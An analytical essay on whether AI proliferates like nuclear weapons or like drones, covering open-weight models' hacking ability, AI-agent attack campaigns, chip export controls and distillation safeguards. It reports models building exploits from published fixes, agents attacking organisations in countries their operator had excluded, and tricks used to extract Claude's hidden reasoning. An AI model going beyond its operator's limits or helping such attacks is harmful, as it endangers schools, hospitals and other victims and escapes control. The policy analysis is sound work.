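A customer who overestimates a cheap model mostly loses money, but an attacker who finds one good enough harms other people. Public figures often compare AI with the atomic bomb, which only a few states have managed to build. AI could instead resemble drones, which are cheap enough for a poor country to use in large numbers to hold off a rich one.

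### What people mean when they compare AI with the bomb

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) collects several comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Elon Musk was talking about the harm AI could do when he said it poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Others were talking about how to control it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear power plants. AI could be as dangerous as the bomb and still be much harder to keep from spreading. Klyman and Piliero think it is harder, and that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities.

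The strategic version of the comparison concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites a report which argues that a country with sole possession of it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The argument depends on sole possession, since the Spaniards would have had less of an advantage if their weapons had been only six months ahead.

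The institute itself calls the analogy imperfect. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive dust in paper filters, so the US government soon knew that its nuclear monopoly had ended. Air sampling would not detect a rival's new AI model, and the rival might not recognise at first what it had built. The bomb's effects were also immediate and visible, whereas even a very capable model may change an army or an economy only as people learn to use it.

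### Six properties compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Small attack drones | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first one | Billions of dollars, mostly for plants | About $1,000 | Billions a year at the frontier, hundreds of millions for some followers |
| Cost of a copy | High, because each needs fissile material | About the same as the first | Almost nothing, plus the hardware to run it |
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material | Parts and factory capacity | Advanced chips |
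| Is reaching a threshold enough? | Yes, to deter an attack on the homeland | No | For some tasks, until defenders improve |
| Can numbers replace quality? | A small arsenal that survives is already enough | To a large extent | Only on tasks the weaker model can sometimes do |
| Does attack or defence gain? | Attack, so states rely on the threat of retaliation | Attack, until cheap interceptors arrive | Probably attack in the short term |

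Developing a frontier model costs as much as a nuclear programme, but copying one costs less than building a drone. Running a million copies at once would still take a huge number of chips, so money limits how much work the copies can do.

Klyman and Piliero see the need for chips as the main similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Just as few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, few organisations have the computing power to build advanced models, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of that power. But every new bomb needs fissile material, whereas a country that could never train Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it on a few racks of processors. Nuclear inspectors can also look for uranium enriched to bomb grade, which civilian power stations don't need. No similar line separates peaceful AI models from dangerous ones, because a model that helps chemists design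 medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The capability needed to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon has barely changed since 1945, because nobody has found a way to protect a city from a warhead that reaches it. With AI, the capability an attacker needs depends on the target. A model that can break into last year's software may fail against this year's, so an attacker has to keep up with improving defences, as drone makers do.

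A large lead in AI could weaken the protection that a small nuclear arsenal gives. The Modern War Institute describes how better sensors and data analysis might reveal missile submarines and mobile launchers, which would make a first strike more tempting. But it expects AI to also help the side hiding its weapons, through decoys and false signals, so the advantage may not last long. If that is right, poor nuclear states will have to spend more on concealment, but they won't suddenly lose their deterrent.

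### Does cheap mass production favour small countries?

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, accepts much of the case for cheap weapons, arguing that removing the crew makes a weapon smaller, faster and disposable. But he calls the idea that drone warfare inherently favours small countries "flatly wrong". He expects huge drone forces, directed by military AI in large data centres, to replace today's improvised ones, much as a few giant companies replaced the fragmented early internet industry. He thinks becoming a superpower of this kind will take investment comparable to that of the Cold War nuclear programmes.

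His argument relies on the need for AI to coordinate weapons, because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of them a day and only AI could react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. If he is right, the system that controls the drones will become expensive even though the drones themselves stay cheap. But he also expects many second-tier powers to acquire substantial forces of AI-controlled drones, since designs, processors and open-weight models are already widely available.

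His account of the wars so far is the weak part of his argument. He attributes Ukraine's success to Russian incompetence and Iran's to an obsolete American military. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because any rich country that does badly can be called incompetent. He also ranks the political and organisational ability to use new weapons as perhaps the most important of his four sources of military power, and a small country can have more of this ability than a large one.

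### Cryptography as a third comparison

Cryptography, the science of codes, resembles AI in ways that neither weapon does. During the Second World War, breaking codes required specialised machines that cost the US Navy about $50,000 each, and for three decades afterwards governments kept most of the field to themselves. In the late 1970s, researchers at MIT published RSA, an encryption method that anyone could use. Personal computers became fast enough to run it comfortably in about the early 1990s. By the end of that decade, the US government had largely lost its fight to restrict strong encryption, because the methods were public, copies were free and people had the hardware at home.

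Like encryption, open-weight models are expensive to run at first, free to copy and easier to use each year as computing gets cheaper. But three academics could invent RSA, while a frontier model takes billions of dollars to build, so the leaders in AI have an advantage that the code-making agencies lacked. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most of them safer. AI helps both attackers and defenders, and cyber security offers the clearest view of which side benefits more from a cheap model.

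### How good are cheap models at hacking?

According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model for cyber work is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so Epoch AI's slightly higher figure of six to seven months in October doesn't mean that the gap widened again over the summer.

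The gap is much smaller on some tests. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) gives Z.ai's own results for finding known flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of building attacks on part of the Chrome browser. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (Mediafax) describes a test in which Vals AI had models break into two simulated company networks.

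| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: lower |
| Building attacks on part of Chrome | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Vals, both networks | DeepSeek: 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% of objectives |
| Vals, harder network only | DeepSeek: 21 of 31 objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 27 of 31 objectives |

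Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 56 successes. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, so on this one test an open-weight model matched it about four months later. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the similarity, because it was arguing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but the result also makes its own product look less special.

The difference in price is far clearer, and it favours DeepSeek. Vals paid $2 to $3 per run with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, which only approved customers can use. An attacker could make six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model. When failure is partly due to chance, those extra attempts can more than make up for a lower success rate.

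Extra attempts don't help if a model can't do the task at all. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, at typical costs of $429 and $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

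GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the best models in the world in July, but by September a model at that level was no use against this target. Astra was on sale by early September. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they would match Astra in about March or April 2027.

### An attack for $1,000

GLM-5.3 didn't need to be the best model to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks in the experiment, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Anyone can compare the old program with the new one. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers the "patch gap". A flaw the maker has already fixed is called an n-day, and one the maker doesn't know about is a zero-day.

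Firefox has about 200 million users. The attacks would have let a criminal read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to attack each of the six releases, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). All six attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found afresh each time. The six successes are therefore good evidence that the model is reliable, but weaker evidence that Firefox had many separate weaknesses. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

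The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on it, a hundred times what was enough for Firefox. A well-defended product can still keep out a cheap model, but Epoch AI warns that better models may succeed.

Claude Mythos Preview had shown similar skills months earlier. Anthropic reports that the model built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox fixes and eight of 21 Windows fixes. The slowest Windows attack took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The restricted model may be faster, but a user who installs updates once a month is exposed to attacks from either model.

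### What attackers use

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. It said attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to models, so some of these attackers may be using closed models, though the NCSC did not say how many.

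The attackers used only known weaknesses. The NCSC says that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following established good practice, such as installing fixes and protecting passwords. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that they are noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect.

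One hacking campaign shows how quickly a large number of AI agents can do damage. On the last day of August, a single operator set a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to exploit two flaws in print-management software. The flaws had been public for four days. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, citing the security company GreyNoise, say that the first break-in came within four hours. The next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually broke into 395 organisations across 48 countries, and half of those organisations were schools. The agents also attacked organisations in some of the 28 countries that the operator had told them to avoid, so the operator did not fully control them.

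Hacking by AI agents looks much more like drone warfare than nuclear strategy. A school's defences may stop most attacks, but agents can try every school. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems connected to the internet, and each has an independent 99% chance of being up to date. The chance that all of them are up to date is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A patient human attacker might never find an outdated system, while agents can check all 200 in minutes.

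### Defenders with a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI give selected organisations early or exclusive access to their best models for security work, so defenders can find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

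The restricted model accounts for only part of Mozilla's success. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company's engineers had already found many unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale. They also had to build a system that sorted the findings, removed duplicates and passed them to the people who write fixes. A company with the model but no such system would have gained much less.

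A study summarised by Mediafax looked at 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict, an increase of about 120% on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, probably a better match, the increase was only about 40%, or 12 flaws a month. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been about to improve anyway. The study also measured how many flaws firms disclosed rather than how many attacks they prevented.

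Governments are trying the same approach. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a British pilot, Project DROMOS, used frontier AI to find hundreds of potential problems in government code. Cheap models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself during this summer's incident with OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article counters that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

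### When is a head start long enough?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. For a flaw that only a frontier model can find, the defenders have to finish four jobs before cheap models catch up:

time to find + time to write the fix + time to release it + time until users install it < lag

Suppose a restricted model finds a software flaw in April, and open-weight models will be able to find it in October. If the software's maker releases a fix in May and everyone installs it by June, users are protected before open-weight models can find the flaw. But if the flaw is in a hospital scanner that gets one update a year, the scanner could still be vulnerable in October, even though defenders have known about the flaw since April.

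Releasing the fix in May also starts a second race, because a cheap model can now learn of the flaw from the fix. It no longer has to be good enough to find the flaw unaided. From then on, the time during which users are exposed is

exposure = time until users install the fix − time needed to build an attack

The table uses the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 needed for Firefox.

| Users install the fix after | Exposure if the attack takes 48 hours | Exposure if the attack takes 12 hours |
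|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 30 days | 28 days | 29.5 days |

The lag between open-weight and frontier models doesn't appear in this formula. If an organisation takes a month to install fixes, an attacker who is four times faster adds only a day and a half of danger, while installing fixes within a week removes more than three weeks. Defenders who use frontier models to find hundreds of flaws a month also publish hundreds of fixes, and each fix can help attackers find the flaw in software that users haven't updated. This may be partly why Firefox was still vulnerable to a cheap model six months after its record month of repairs.

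Organisations can be slow to install updates because they often have to check that an update won't crash other systems, and many updates require downtime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises them to find and deal with flaws within hours, not days. Few hospitals or schools could do that today. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

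Defenders need a new interceptor for each drone, but a single software fix stops every attack that depends on the same flaw, on every computer that installs it. The fix can also be copied as easily as an AI model. If automatic updates became fast and safe enough for hospital systems as well as browsers, the balance could shift towards defenders, and the side with the better model would again have time to use its lead.

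### Where both comparisons fail

AI is like nuclear weapons in how frontier models are made. Developing one costs billions and depends on a scarce physical input, and most countries can't do it. The comparison also fits the hardest targets, such as Zero Energy, where a model achieves nothing unless it has the necessary ability. AI is more like drones once a developer releases a model's weights. Attackers can then use large numbers of cheap agents against thousands of weakly defended targets, and both sides have to keep adapting. Most of the attacks the NCSC now sees are of this drone-like kind.

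Nuclear weapons and drones both take time to build, even for someone who has the design. An open-weight model is ready for use within hours of its release, so anyone with suitable hardware can quickly close a gap that took years to open. The Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security mainly means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

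Nuclear bombs also have few uses outside war, and drones have a limited range of civilian uses, whereas a general-purpose AI model can write software, translate contracts and find security flaws with the same weights. A government can judge what the owner of a stockpile of warheads can do with it, but a hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 to check its own network has the same file as a criminal who wants to break into that network.

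## Can companies and governments keep a lead from spreading?

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take the file back, so anyone who wants to keep a lead has to act earlier. Governments can limit rivals' access to chips. Developers can stop rivals from training on their models' answers, keep their best models private, or choose not to publish weights.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit the compute Chinese developers have to train models and serve customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute those developers have obtained anyway, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

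| Source of compute | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14% of the world's estimated 20 million.

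Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025. Court cases and press investigations document almost 300,000 of these. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. Epoch AI's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

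Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This suggests that Chinese companies already use rented chips for large training runs, which ChinaTalk doubted they could do.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November targets this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 ×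 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than ten years. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in five months. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts in many places to serve customers or run small experiments, but the rule adds together data centres that work as a single system.

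The rule could fail in court. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this suggests that the department thought it needed a new law. The rule may also be hard to enforce, because a Chinese customer can conceal its identity by buying through an intermediary.

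Chinese laboratories have evidently been using chips that the United States does not let them import. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many cores the processor has. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of these numbers from published weights. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, as The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* points out. The companies may have rented them abroad.

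American policy on older chips has been less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, partly because Beijing restricted imports to promote Chinese chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia stopped shipments in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Those chips would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total.

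Chinese-made chips can't yet replace American ones. David Feith, who argues for US export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. US restrictions on chipmaking machines have significantly slowed China's chip industry, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. These restrictions may matter more in the long run than the ban on chips, because processors are much easier to smuggle than the equipment for a chip factory.

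### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

The controls have not clearly lengthened China's lag, which has averaged seven months since 2023. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed steady because the gap in compute has not changed much. AI Frontiers concludes that chip restrictions have not stopped Chinese laboratories from producing competitive models, though they may have made it harder to serve many customers. The steady lag does not prove that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

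The November rule could have a larger effect. If Chinese developers lost all their rented capacity, they would keep 64% of their compute. If their remaining compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, they would regain the lost amount after

ln(1 ÷ 0.64) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.32 years

or about four months. The delay would be longer if their compute grew more slowly, which is likely because renting was one of their main ways to expand.

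Moonshot AI depends on foreign data centres more than most. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to them, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights were released. If each major model starts three months behind and falls another month behind each month until the next one is released, the average lag would rise from six months (3 + 6 ÷ 2) to nine (3 + 12 ÷ 2). Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both averages.

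These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule has barely taken effect. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted there, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

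Shortages also encourage developers to find ways around them. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If Chinese developers learn to train their best models on Chinese chips, the United States will have delayed them but lost its future influence over them.

### Measures against distillation

American developers have tried to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. They forbid it in their terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide their models' full reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added more safeguards in October. One stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to trick Claude into writing out its reasoning.

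Terms of service are hard to enforce against a company in another country, and distillation is not in itself illegal. To ban a rival's accounts, a developer must first distinguish them from those of ordinary customers. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February made about 16.5 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 690 per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily send that many requests in a few weeks. Collecting DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples through the same number of accounts would take only about 33 questions per account. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, considers distillation very hard to police. A developer can look for accounts that share payment details or ask similar questions, but rivals can learn to disguise these signs.

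Some evidence suggests that the newer safeguards work. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better protection against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Chan told Lin that such measures are likely to affect updates to existing models first, because developers use other models' answers mostly in second-stage training. Limits on compute would have more effect on the large first-stage runs behind new flagship models.

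Export controls on chips give Chinese companies a stronger reason to distil American models, because distillation is worth more to a laboratory with less compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it in training, according to NDTV. Safeguards against distillation make the export controls more effective by making this shortcut harder to use.

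The US government has done less about distillation than about chips. Its security agencies published their accusations in September, but by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, or adopted a broad policy against distillation. China has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

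### Keeping the best models private

Rivals can't query a model that a company keeps for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people and reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. According to the article, one of the unreleased models helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

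The employees' reason is safety, but keeping a model private also protects a lead. Distillation may save a follower ten months or more. Followers can still learn from older public models, so withholding the newest one would probably delay them by only part of that time.

Withholding a model reduces sales. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If keeping its best model private cut sales by a tenth, the company would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue a quarter, three times its operating loss for that quarter. Lower sales would free some chips for research, which is worth a lot to a company short of chips. But a developer that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing can't give up much revenue for long.

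Competition makes this harder still. If Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI sells one that is just as good, Anthropic loses customers and Chinese laboratories can distil OpenAI's model instead. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, but by mid-June it was selling Claude Fable 5, which was almost as capable. A leader can hold a model back for much longer if its rivals do the same or can't match it.

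Keeping a model private doesn't prevent accidents either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including this summer's attack on Hugging Face.

### Who pays for free models?

The supply of open-weight models depends on companies choosing to pay for training them and then give them away. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model, Avocado, closed, though it said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is now closed. Baidu, another large Chinese company, instead released its ERNIE 4.5 model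 openly after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Most of these decisions make commercial sense. A company that is behind can use a free model to attract developers and attention, but once its model is good enough to sell, it gives up more revenue by publishing the weights. Amazon can earn money from Ergo by renting out the machines that run it, but MiniMax has no comparable business. Its revenue from customers covers only a small part of its research spending, and investors fund most of the work. If they stop funding it, MiniMax may have to close its models or stop making them.

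Most of the best open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies, so a few decisions could greatly reduce the supply. An order from Beijing to keep new models in China would affect all of these companies. The models they have already published would remain available but would gradually fall further behind.

According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and developers in China worry about a ban. Zhou reports that the US government has so far preferred narrower measures, such as supporting American open-weight models and barring government agencies from buying Chinese ones.

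A full U.S. ban on Chinese-built models would mostly affect people who obey the law. American companies that host the models would have to stop, but criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded, and so could everyone outside the United States. A ban would reduce Chinese developers' influence and income but do little to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

### The lag as time to prepare

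Restrictions can help even if they only delay a technology's spread. Software companies with early access to frontier models have shown that a few months can be enough to test what a new model can do and prepare defences before anyone can download an equally capable one.

How long defenders have to prepare depends on when they learn of the danger. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Defenders have seven months to prepare if they learn what the model can do in January, but only four if they learn in April. If the developer keeps the model private and tells nobody, a rival may independently reach the same ability before anyone has prepared. Developers that withhold models for safety therefore need to tell governments and defenders what those models can do.

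A delay also has to last long enough for people to build a defence. Programmers can fix a software flaw within days, but nobody can develop and distribute a treatment for a new nerve agent in six months. For dangers like that, a short delay postpones the harm without reducing it, so supporters of restriction have a stronger case for keeping the dangerous ability out of released models altogether.

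### Why rules based on training compute miss later models

Governments need a way to decide which models to test. Several laws use training compute, because developers can estimate it before training begins and new abilities have usually appeared first in very large models. The European Union's 2024 AI Act set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and California's 2025 law on frontier models used 10²⁶.

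Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues assume that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. The table shows how quickly a model of unchanged ability would fall below both thresholds at that rate.

| Year of training | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
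| 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the European compute threshold would probably have covered OpenAI's o1 but missed DeepSeek's R1, which took about a tenth of the compute to train.

Distillation makes the problem worse. Training a student with 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

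which is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. The student's original training took far more, but the teacher's training doesn't appear in the student's total unless the law says that it must.

Even frontier models can fall below California's compute threshold, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did. Lowering the threshold each year would catch later models, but also a growing number of harmless ones from universities and small companies. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test every model that might have them. A compute threshold works better for finding the first model with a new ability than for tracking later models that have it. If testing the first model reveals a danger, governments can look for the same ability in smaller models.

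The United States recently abandoned a January 2025 export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster reports that the new chip rule formally abolished it. Developers of closed models now depend mainly on their own security to keep rivals from stealing the weights.

### Who should control the best models?

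Critics of restriction fear that it will leave a few companies in control of a technology everyone needs. Chan describes the contest as one between open innovation and closed control. A customer with an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Cheap Chinese models also probably contributed to the price cuts of August 2026. If governments removed these models, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other and with Google, but they would have less reason to keep prices low.

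China's Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry is defending Chinese companies, and Beijing also restricts chip imports when that suits its industry. But chip controls do concentrate computing power by design, and they affect harmless research as well as dangerous work.

Open-weight models only partly remedy concentration. They let many more people use AI, but very few organisations can afford to train a leading model. A country that relies on Kimi instead of Claude has more control over the model it already has, but still depends on Moonshot AI for the next one.

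The two sides could agree on some limits. Anthropic gives its least restricted model only to vetted organisations, and Moonshot AI removed cyber security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but published the rest of the model. Both measures restrict particular abilities and leave most uses open. The two sides would find it much harder to agree on models that never leave the company. Mills reports that some people in the industry want frontier developers to keep their best models and sell only products built with them. That would make distillation harder and keep dangerous abilities from criminals. But a few executives would decide who benefits from the most capable AI, and outsiders would have no independent way to check what it can do.
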